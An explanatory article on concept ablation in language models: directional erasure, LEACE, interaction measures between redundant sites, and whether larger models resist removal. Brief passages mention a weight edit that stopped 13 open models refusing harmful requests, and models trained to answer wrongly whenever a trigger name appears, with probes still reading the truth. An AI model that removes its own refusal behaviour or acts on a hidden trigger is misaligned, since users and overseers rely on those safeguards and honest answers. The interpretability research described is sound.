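# Do larger language models spread concepts so widely that no single intervention removes them?

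## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. Along the way, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which vary with the content of the text. For example, praise and complaints produce different activations, as do singular and plural nouns, and true and false statements. A concept's representation is the pattern in the activations that differs depending on whether the concept is present in the text. To learn what a representation does, researchers often delete it partway through the computation, let the model finish, and see how its answers change.

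When researchers try to remove a concept from a language model, the model often changes less than they expected. One possible explanation is that larger models store each concept in more places, so no single deletion removes all of it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a place, a single deletion and removal.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

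Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, and a layer contains many heads side by side. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components. After the last layer a matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector behind the prediction is a sum:

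final stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A researcher can therefore delete one term, but the terms from later layers then change too, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered stream. This makes the total effect of a deletion hard to predict.

A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of coordinates in its residual stream. In the standard design, each layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters. In Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the 160-million-parameter version has 12 layers and a width of 768, while the 410-million-parameter version has 24 layers and a width of 1,024 (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). So a larger model usually has more layers that can rewrite a concept and more room for it within each layer.

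### Finding a concept direction and deleting it

Researchers locate a concept using pairs of sentences that differ in it. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and plurality. He recorded the residual stream at the last token of every sentence, averaged the activations of each class, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length one. The resulting vector, u, is the concept direction.

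The direction can only be as good as the sentence pairs it is computed from. Human raters checked a sample of Henry's pairs and found that the "absent" sentences for moral valence were morally bad rather than neutral. That direction therefore runs from morally bad to morally good, not from the absence of moral content to its presence.

Suppose the stream had three coordinates instead of 768. Let the average activation be (4, 5, 1) for sentences with the concept and (1, 1, 1) for sentences without it. The difference is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Directional ablation now takes any activation h and subtracts whatever part of it lies along u:

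h' = h − (h·u)u

For h = (5, 5, 2), the dot product h·u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has no component along u. The third coordinate is unchanged.

The same formula maps both class averages to (0.16, −0.12, 1). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal averages. Deleting the difference between the averages therefore erases a two-class concept for every linear classifier at that layer, at least on the sentences used to compute the averages. Nonlinear traces of the concept may remain, and the rest of the network could use them because it is nonlinear.

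The guarantee does not hold if u is obtained another way. Many studies take it from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. In a two-coordinate example from Jiang, the model stores a binary value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can recover y exactly from the second coordinate. Deleting the difference of averages would have removed both copies, because it points along both coordinates. In every case Jiang checked, a refitted probe regained the original accuracy after the first probe's direction was deleted.

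Researchers must also choose what replaces the deleted content. Zero ablation sets it to zero. In the toy example, sentences with the concept average 6.4 along u and sentences without it average 1.4, so zero lies below both averages and may be a value that later layers rarely receive. Mean ablation uses the overall average, which is 3.9 here if the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen text, which keeps the activation realistic but brings in some of that text's content. Researchers can also use these three methods to replace the whole output of a component, such as an attention head. Damage after zero ablation may come from losing the concept or from the unusual value, and comparing the result with the other two methods helps to tell which.

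Activation patching turns resampling into a controlled experiment. The researcher runs the model on two chosen inputs, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes to match the first run. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), deleting information tests whether the behavior depends on it, whereas patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior. The two tests can disagree. Jiang trained Mamba-130M, which uses a running state instead of attention, to track whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones. Patching the stream at one late layer recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in logits between the two runs, but ablating a single probe direction had almost no effect at any layer.

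### Three outcomes of a removal

A concept can be "removed" by an ablation in three senses, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. Local erasure means that a freshly trained probe can no longer read the concept at the layer of the intervention. Lasting erasure means that a probe cannot read it at the last layer either. Behavioral removal means that the model's answers no longer depend on the concept.

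In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) came close to erasing a concept at one layer but barely changed the model's behavior. The concept was whether the model had memorized a passage, such as the opening of a well-known software license, and could recite it. They trained a probe on several memorized passages and paraphrased controls, then tested it on a passage it had not seen. From its accuracy they subtracted the accuracy of the same procedure on two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. In Pythia-70M, this gap peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer, and projecting out the probe's direction there cut it to 0.161. The gap partly recovered by the sixth and last layer, and the model continued to recite the memorized text. The log-probability it gave to that text fell by at most 0.116 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, a small change.

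Later layers may have rebuilt the signal from what remained, or the recitation may never have used that direction. Only the first explanation involves redundancy, so a behavior's survival after a deletion is weak evidence of redundancy unless someone has shown that the model used the deleted direction.

An intervention can also suppress a model's recall of material that a probe can still identify. In a small transformer that Rupa and Andy had trained to recall planted sentences, MEMIT, an established weight-editing method, lowered the probability of recall from 0.978 to below 0.0001, but a probe still identified the memorized material with an accuracy of 1.000.

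An older experiment found local erasure without lasting erasure. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and trained new probes on all the layers above. After deletion from one of the first seven layers, those probes came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. Lasting erasure is often partial. Henry scores an ablation by the separation that remains at the last layer, where separation is the distance between the two class averages relative to the spread within the classes. Across 29 models, deleting a concept direction lowered separation by 66.3 percent on average, leaving about a third, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.07 percent.

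Which outcome matters depends on the purpose. Someone who monitors a model by reading its activations wants to know whether a readable concept also drives the answers, because a concept can be readable without affecting them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer. A developer who edits a model to stop it from reciting a text needs behavioral removal, and probably erasure as well, since content that remains in the model may come back with further training. An auditor might delete the direction for an applicant's gender, see the same hiring recommendations and conclude that the model ignores gender. She would be wrong if the model was still using a second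 copy of the concept.

### Four meanings of "a single intervention"

Removing a concept from a language model can mean ablating one component, ablating one direction at one layer, ablating one direction at every layer, or making one edit to the weights. Suppose ten heads contribute equally to a concept, all writing it along the same direction. Ablating one head removes a tenth of the concept, while projecting out the direction after the last head removes all of it. If instead one head writes the concept along two directions, ablating the head removes the concept, but projecting out only one of the directions leaves part of it. Larger models might therefore spread concepts too widely for one component ablation to remove them but not for one directional ablation, or the reverse. Component ablation has the most room to weaken with size because larger models have more components. Aamir and Bin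 Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, scanned 1,920 heads in their largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

After a concept is ablated at a single layer, any later layer can write it again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an example from outside language. After a measure of how extended a celestial object looks was erased, the next attention step made it almost fully readable again. A linear probe then explained 90.9 percent of its variance, against 91.2 percent in the intact model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro, a language model that passes the text through the same layers several times. Deleting one concept direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact, but deleting ten in that pass left only 6. The one-direction result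 alone would suggest that the second pass hardly matters.

Ablation at every layer closes that route, and it comes in two versions. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same vector at every layer. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and computed the difference between the average activations before a model abandoned its answer and before it kept it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they projected this direction out at three points in every layer. This reduced the rate at which the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), roughly a quarter of the original rate.

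However, a fixed vector may match a concept well at one depth and hardly at all at another, because the concept's direction changes across layers. Henry compared the direction at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept forms. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.285. Belrose and colleagues instead computed a new erasure at each layer, taking the earlier erasures into account. When they removed part of speech this way from LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Their erasure at single layers of BERT had only mild effects up to layer 8. This difference is consistent with later layers restoring what one layer loses, but BERT and LLaMA differ in too many ways for the comparison to test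 that idea.

Editing the weights makes a deletion permanent. Ablating a direction u at every layer can be done this way, by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − u(uᵀW), so that no component can write along u. According to Henry, Arditi and colleagues (2024) used such an edit to stop 13 open models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on other abilities. Other edits are far more local. Rupa and Andy traced the recall of a planted sentence in one of their small trained transformers to one of 32 heads. Changing only that head, which holds 0.76 percent of the parameters, almost eliminated the recall. A model this small, trained for the purpose, is close to the easiest case for such an edit.

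### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis itself contains three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The spread claim is that as models grow, more sites contribute to a concept's effect, or more sites can compensate for one another when one is lost. The difficulty claim is that the same kind of ablation removes less of the concept's influence in a larger model, even when it is equally well aimed and equally strong relative to the natural difference between the classes. The causal claim is that removal gets harder because spread or redundancy has grown.

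A larger model could spread a concept more widely without making it harder to remove. If a hundred attention heads in a large model write along one direction, where a small model uses ten, a single projection after the last head still removes their whole contribution. Removal could also get harder with no change in spread, for instance because the other components of a larger model react more strongly to damage, or because researchers estimate its concept directions less accurately. To support the claim that wider spread makes removal harder, an experiment would have to vary redundancy while holding model size fixed, or show that deleting all the copies together makes the large model as easy to change as the small one.

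Even testing whether concepts get harder to remove as models grow requires a concept that can be found at every size compared. Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving in to an objection in any model with 3 billion parameters or fewer. To count as usable, a direction had to score 0.70 at distinguishing giving in from holding firm on questions left out of the fitting, where chance is 0.5. The direction scored 0.778 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.710 in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating it had no detectable effect. The ablation could just as easily have failed because the direction was poorly estimated as because the concept was represented redundantly.

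## How to measure whether a concept is spread or duplicated

To tell a redundant site from one the model hardly uses, a researcher needs more than one ablation and a graded measure of the answer. The usual measure is the output margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", so the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

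### Three ways to reach a margin of 4

Three hypothetical models each answer a question with a margin of 4, and in each the margin drops to 0 once every site that carries the concept is removed.

In the additive model, four sites each add 1 to the margin, so removing one site leaves 3 and removing two leaves 2. The second model has two full copies of the concept. Each copy can supply the whole margin of 4, and later layers need only one, so removing one copy leaves 4 and removing both leaves 0. The third model is a chain in which one site computes an input the other needs, so removing either site leaves 0.

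Ablating one site at a time would cause a modest loss in the additive model, a total loss in the chain and no loss in the model with copies. From the last result, a researcher might well conclude that neither copy had anything to do with the concept.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same patterns as logic gates: ADDER for additive sites, OR for copies, and AND for sites that must all be present, as in a chain. They looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. They sorted the connections between components into gates, then cut one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the output changed. Cutting two connections did about as much damage as cutting one in AND gates, but much more in ADDER gates.

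Cutting a single OR connection had little effect, but this partly follows from the sorting rule, which assigns a connection to an OR gate only if removing it alone seemed not to matter. The origins of the connections are better evidence. Connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, whereas AND gates typically combined inputs from components with different functions.

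### The interaction between two sites

Let L(A) be the drop in the margin after ablating site A, and L(A, B) the drop after ablating A and B together. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

For two of the additive sites, this is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For the copies, it is 4 − 0 − 0 = +4. For the chain, it is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, because adding the individual losses counts the same loss twice.

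| | Two of four additive sites | Two copies | Two links of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating one | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Loss from ablating both | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Joint loss minus best single loss | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gain from restoring one alone | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Subtracting only the largest single loss instead tests whether a second ablation achieves anything beyond the first. The result is positive for both additive sites and copies, so it cannot separate spread from redundancy. Henry applied this measure to concept directions at several depths, using separation instead of the output margin, and found slightly negative averages in two of three models. None of the three worked cases produces a negative value. One explanation he offers is that deleting an earlier direction shifts the activations, so the stored later direction no longer fits them.

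Some researchers read the sign of the interaction the other way round. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), on medical language models, and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a transformer for particle physics, both use this formula and label negative values redundancy. That label would be right if the researcher added sites to an empty model instead of removing them from a complete one. Adding either copy alone gains 4, but adding both also gains only 4, which is 4 less than the sum of the separate gains. For two sites, the interaction from adding is the negative of the interaction from removing.

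In the particle-physics model, the damage from ablating two heads separately adds up to 2.244, but the damage from ablating them together is only 0.732. Interchangeable copies would do little damage when removed separately and more when removed together. Here, removing at least one of the heads alone did 1.122 or more, which exceeds the damage from removing both, so removing the other head as well must have undone part of the damage. A simple chain cannot explain this either, because removing both heads would then do as much damage as the more harmful of the two single removals.

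Both signs occur in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated three heads that write the right name to the output and eight known backup heads. The losses from ablating each head alone added up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together gave a loss of 1.30, the kind of excess that copies produce. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested 36 pairs of heads in which one depends on positional information from the other, and found a negative interaction in every pair.

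Testing pairs can miss duplication. If a model has three full copies of a concept and needs only one, ablating any one or two of them causes no loss, so every pairwise interaction is 0. Only ablating all three causes the loss of 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the loss from ablating a larger set as the sum of the single losses plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within it. With three copies, the entire loss is in the term for the triple.

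Adding sites has the opposite weakness. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that outputs whether an odd number of its three binary inputs equal 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third. Some standard scores for pairs of inputs are 0 for this system, while others are plus or minus 1/4, which wrongly suggests a relation between two inputs when the relation involves all three.

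Aghilar and colleagues instead measure what each site adds in every context, meaning with every combination of the other sites present. An additive site always adds 1. A copy adds 4 when it is alone and nothing when the other copy is present, while a chain link adds nothing alone and 4 when its partner is present. Some sites behave like a copy in one context and like a link in another, and a single signed number cannot represent both. The full analysis takes 2ⁿ measurements for n sites, so they ran it exhaustively on only ten units in GPT-2, which have 1,024 combinations.

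A weak intervention can also produce an interaction near zero. Suppose later layers add up the two copies but cap the total at 4. Removing half of each copy leaves 2 + 2 = 4, so the margin does not change, even though full removal would produce an interaction of +4. Similarly, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between one component and the rest of the model shrinks as the replacement activations get closer to the originals, and vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. Resampling from a nearly identical prompt may therefore miss redundancy that a larger change would expose.

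### Removing a site and restoring it

Another test takes less compute because it needs only two measurements per site and no combinations of sites. The researcher ablates a site in a normal run, then restores it by activation patching in a run on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. Removing a copy leaves the margin unchanged, but restoring it brings back the full 4. Removing a chain link loses the full 4, but restoring it alone brings back nothing. An additive site changes the margin by 1 in both cases. Chen and colleagues use this contrast to sort connections into gates.

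The test cannot identify a site's partner. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a head that raised the margin by 2.575 when restored but lowered it by only 0.294 when removed. Four of the backup heads also had a larger effect when restored than when removed, which suggests that they duplicate the main name-writing heads. But ablating the main heads changed the effects of three of these backup heads by at most 0.02 each. The effects of these three depend on the rest of the model in some way, but the heads do not compensate for the loss of the main heads, at least under this kind of ablation.

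A copy may also contribute nothing until the other copy fails. Gong and colleagues construct a model in which such a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same influence on the output and the same single-ablation effect, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them. Their method ablates the known sites first, then ranks the other components by how much their ablation effects grow. They tested it on the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, including eight that earlier work had identified as backups. The ranking reached an ROC-AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. The method is fast, but the researcher must know which sites to ablate first.

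### An effective number of sites

The participation ratio turns a list of contributions c₁, …, cₙ into an effective number of sites:

participation ratio = (c₁ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

The ratio is the square of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their squares. Contributions of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 16/4 = 4. Contributions of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also add up to 4, but they give 16/13.72, or about 1.17, because one site supplies nearly all of the total.

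This ratio is a reasonable measure of spread, but it cannot detect copies because it doesn't capture what happens when a site is missing. If the contributions are single-ablation losses, removing either of two copies causes no loss, so both contributions are 0 and the ratio is undefined. If the contributions are the amounts each site writes toward the right answer, two active copies writing 4 each give 64/32 = 2, the same as two additive sites writing 2 each. A working copy with a dormant backup gives 1, the same as a site with no backup.

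The ratio also depends on how the researcher divides the model into sites. Splitting each of the four equal sites into halves that contribute 0.5 doubles the ratio to 8 without changing the model. Negative contributions, which occur in real models, can also push the ratio below one site. GPT-2 small, for example, has two heads that push toward the wrong name. Contributions of 3, 3 and −2 add up to 4 but give a ratio of 16/22, or about 0.73. Taking their absolute values raises the ratio to about 2.9, but it then measures how many sites are active rather than how many produce the net effect.

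### The smallest set that removes the effect

The most direct test of whether one deletion is enough is to find the smallest set of sites whose joint ablation removes a stated share of the effect. At a share of 90 percent, the set must remove 3.6 of the margin of 4. That takes all four sites in the additive case, both copies in the duplicated case, and one link in the chain. If the four additive contributions are instead 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, one site is enough at 90 percent but all four are needed at 100 percent, so a result is hard to interpret without the share. The size of the set also does not show why removal is hard, because two copies and two additive sites that contribute 2 each both require a set of two.

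Finding this set takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Aamir and Bin Adil scanned, the 1,920 heads form 1.8 million pairs and almost 1.2 billion triples. An exhaustive search is therefore less feasible in larger models, which are the ones the hypothesis is about.

Removing the most damaging site, then the next most damaging, and so on, fails when a concept has copies, because removing any one copy alone causes a loss of 0. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure in automated searches that discard components one by one. Such a search drops the first copy it tests as irrelevant, then keeps the other as essential. The remaining components give a compact account of how the model produces the answer but an incomplete list of what to delete. A removing set must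 include every copy and every additive site, but only one link from each chain.

Ablating a larger set of components does not always remove more of a concept. Vaidvanathan and colleagues lowered the margin of GPT-2 small by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads known to matter for the task, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144. The other 118 heads raise the margin while the 26 are intact and lower it once the 26 are ablated. So when ablating a large set fails to remove a concept, a search that skips the smaller sets inside it may miss one that works.

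### The least push that changes an answer

In October, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, proposed a measure that sounds similar. The causal robustness margin is the size of the smallest internal intervention that changes a model's answer:

R*(x) = min { size of I : the answer to x under intervention I differs from the original answer }

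Researchers estimated this with the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each layer and each vocabulary token, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. For each question, they took the token that the lens read out most often in the last ten layers. They then pushed the activations forward and backward along that token's direction in all ten layers at once. They increased the push in steps of 1 percent of the activation's length until the meaning of the answer changed or the push reached 50 percent.

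The test covered three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five sets of questions. On average, changing a correct answer took a stronger push than changing a wrong one. On PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and things, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers changed at an average push of 12.7 percent and its wrong ones at 4.3 percent.

This measures how fragile an answer is, not how many sites support it. Suppose a push of strength α lowers the output margin by 10α. An answer with a margin of 4 then flips at α = 0.4 and one with a margin of 1 flips at α = 0.1, whether the margin comes from one site or forty. Komanduri and colleagues also push ten layers together so that later layers cannot restore the original concept. That is sensible for measuring fragility, but it overrides the redundancy that an ablation study is meant to detect. Because they try only one direction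 per question, a smaller push in another direction might also change the answer.

### What a right-or-wrong score hides

Many studies report only whether the answer is still correct after an ablation. In the additive model, ablating one site lowers the margin from 4 to 3, and ablating three lowers it to 1. The answer stays correct in both cases, so the sites look unnecessary if only accuracy is measured, even though ablating three of them removes three quarters of the margin. In the Ouro experiment, deleting one direction left all 42 correct answers intact, but the margins may have shrunk.

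Accuracy can also make sites with additive effects look like copies. If the four sites are split into two pairs, removing either pair leaves a margin of 2 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves a margin of 0, a tie. Accuracy therefore drops only when both pairs are removed, which is the pattern expected from redundancy. But the margin falls by 2 when either pair is removed and by 4 when both are, so the interaction measured by margin is 0.

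The drop in accuracy also depends on the model's original margins. If an ablation reduces every margin by 1, a model with margins of 4 on all questions still answers them all correctly, while a model with margins of 0.5 on half of them gets that half wrong. The deficit, meaning the direct loss before any compensation, could be the same in both. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name-writing heads and their eight backups reduced the average margin of 2.57 by 1.30, but Gong and colleagues still measured 71.4 percent accuracy.

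Probabilities are graded, but they can also distort interactions. If there are only two possible answers, and removing either of two sites lowers the margin from 4 to 3 while removing both lowers it to 2, the probability of the right answer falls from 98.2 percent to 95.3 percent with one site removed and to 88.1 percent with both removed. These drops are 2.9 and 10.1 percentage points, so the sites show a positive interaction of about 4.2 points in probability, even though their effects on the margin are exactly additive.

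## Several directions for one concept within a layer

A concept could occupy several directions at the same layer, and a wider model would have room for more of them. Even so, deleting one direction is enough to stop linear probes from reading a two-valued concept at that layer, whatever the model's width. *LEACE* proves a theorem which implies that hiding a concept with k classes from linear probes never requires deleting more than k − 1 directions.

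### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an activation x the score w·x + b. The average score of a class is therefore the score of its average activation. If two classes have the same average activation, they get the same average score for every choice of w and b.

Researchers usually train probes by minimizing a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score cannot increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality). If the classes have the same average activation, a linear classifier also gives them the same average score, so this replacement turns its predictions into a constant guess. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

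Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier that starts from the best constant guess can lower its cross-entropy by moving w slightly in the direction of the difference.

If a concept has k classes, the differences between the first class's average and the other k − 1 averages span at most k − 1 directions, and deleting those directions makes all the averages equal. One direction is therefore enough for singular versus plural, and 17 are enough for 18 parts of speech. Ten copies of a binary concept along ten directions still produce only one difference between averages, as the two copies in Jiang's example do.

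The guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy. Suppose one coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 when the concept is present, and 1, 1 and −2 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, but a rule that labels every negative value "present" is right four times out of six. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not learn this rule, because the two large errors would raise the loss more than the four correct answers would lower it.

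### A worked example

In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate is 1 or −1 at random. The second equals the first plus 1 if the concept is present, and the first minus 1 if it is absent. This gives four equally common activations, which change as follows under three kinds of deletion:

| Activation | Concept | Mean difference deleted | LEACE | Classifier's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
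| (1, 2) | present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The average activation is (0, 1) with the concept and (0, −1) without it, so the mean difference points along the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves two points, each shared by one activation with the concept and one without it, so no classifier, linear or not, can recover the concept.

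LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves the same result with a smaller edit. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the differences between the class averages, and reverses the rescaling. In this example, it replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which contains no information about the concept but partly predicts the second. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for plain deletion.

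### When a binary concept survives

If a newly trained probe can still detect a binary concept at the layer where a researcher removed the difference between its class means, there are three possible reasons. The model may encode the concept nonlinearly, the researcher may have estimated the means badly, or the test data may differ from the data used to estimate them.

A nonlinear encoding can leave no mean difference to delete. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when the concept is present, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both classes average to (0, 0), but the product of the two coordinates is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a nonlinear probe can identify the class every time.

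Training can push a model toward this kind of encoding. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that used LEACE to erase the background of an image at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, while training all the model's parameters. At that layer, a refitted linear probe scored an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The two classes had the same average activation but varied around it in different directions. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers. Belrose and colleagues had wondered whether training could get around linear erasure in this way, as it did here. Ordinary language models aren't trained against an eraser, though, so their training doesn't reward making a concept unreadable to linear probes in the same way.

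Poor estimation is easier to fix, at least in principle. With too few examples, the computed averages differ from the true ones, so deleting the difference between the computed averages leaves part of the true difference behind. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* reports that, on galaxies held out from the fitting, a linear probe explained 90.3 percent of the variance in the measure of extent before erasure and essentially none afterward. The estimate was therefore good enough in this model, and the measure's recovery after the next attention step did not come from a second linear direction that the deletion had missed.

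Test data can differ from the fitting data without containing any unusual examples. In the nonlinear example above, suppose the second coordinate is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text. A linear probe fails on the mixture, but on formal text alone, the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports this kind of leakage in embeddings from every encoder it covers. On one dataset, the embeddings passed two standard audits after LEACE, but the erased attribute could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.771 when a related variable was held fixed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise reports that low linear leakage overall doesn't generally imply low leakage within each class of the model's task.

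Something similar may explain a result on gender bias in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's representations of their short biographies. The rate at which it correctly identified a profession differed between women and men by 0.198 (root mean square across professions). Erasing gender from the representations cut this gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. LEACE equalizes the average representations of women and men across all the biographies, not within each profession, so the retrained classifier may have used differences that remained within professions.

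### Why older methods removed so many directions

Before LEACE, researchers often had to delete dozens of directions to erase one concept, which made it look as if the concept was spread across all of them. A common method was INLP (iterative nullspace projection; Ravfogel et al., 2020), which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats.

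A classifier's weights don't always point along the mean difference. In the worked example, the classifier that separates the classes with the widest margin subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which cancels the random part and leaves exactly 1 or −1. Deleting its direction gives the last column of the table. The class averages still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a new classifier can get three of the four points right. INLP therefore needs a second round to remove the concept, and deleting both directions reduces every activation to (0, 0), whereas deleting the mean difference removes the concept with one direction.

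The gap is much larger in real models. To remove part of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE did the most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues argue that because INLP deletes so much else, its effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part of speech. Elazar and colleagues used INLP on BERT, so the same doubt applies to the changes in behavior they measured.

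RLACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022, trains a classifier to predict the concept from projected activations while training the projection to make that prediction as hard as possible. It therefore searches for the direction whose removal leaves the least information for any linear classifier to use, rather than the direction that a single classifier uses. For gender in BERT, RLACE came close to perfect erasure with a small edit, and INLP did not. LEACE achieved perfect erasure with one direction and ran about 100 times faster than RLACE.

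The choice of method can create an apparent trend with model size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares both older methods on activations that indicate whether a statement is correct, in five models ranging from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters. After 32 rounds of INLP, a detector still had an AUC of 0.58 in GPT-2 and 0.60 in GPT-2 Large, but 0.72 to 0.75 in the three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. From these numbers alone, the larger models seem to spread correctness over more directions.

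However, deleting a single RLACE direction lowered the AUC to about chance (0.479 to 0.505) in all five models. If those scores came from freshly trained probes, one direction held everything a linear probe could detect at every model size. The larger models also had higher AUCs before any deletion (0.908 to 0.941) than the two GPT-2 models (0.766 and 0.792), and 32 directions are a smaller share of the dimensions in a wider model's activations.

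According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a single direction also mediates a behavior, refusal, in the models that Arditi and colleagues edited.

### Part of speech in models of different sizes

The erasure of part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, described earlier, belongs to a series that covers three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, each with the same random control. Belrose and colleagues also tried SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that deletes the differences between class averages by plain projection, without LEACE's adjustment for correlations. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

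| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | LEACE minus random | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 1.80 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 1.53 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.91 | 4.17 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.57 | 4.69 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 3.26 |
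| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 1.34 | 3.16 |

The damage from this kind of erasure grows steadily with model size in LLaMA, from 1.04 to 1.34 bits. In Pythia it moves up and down, but it is greater in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. If larger models could compensate for it, the damage should shrink with size.

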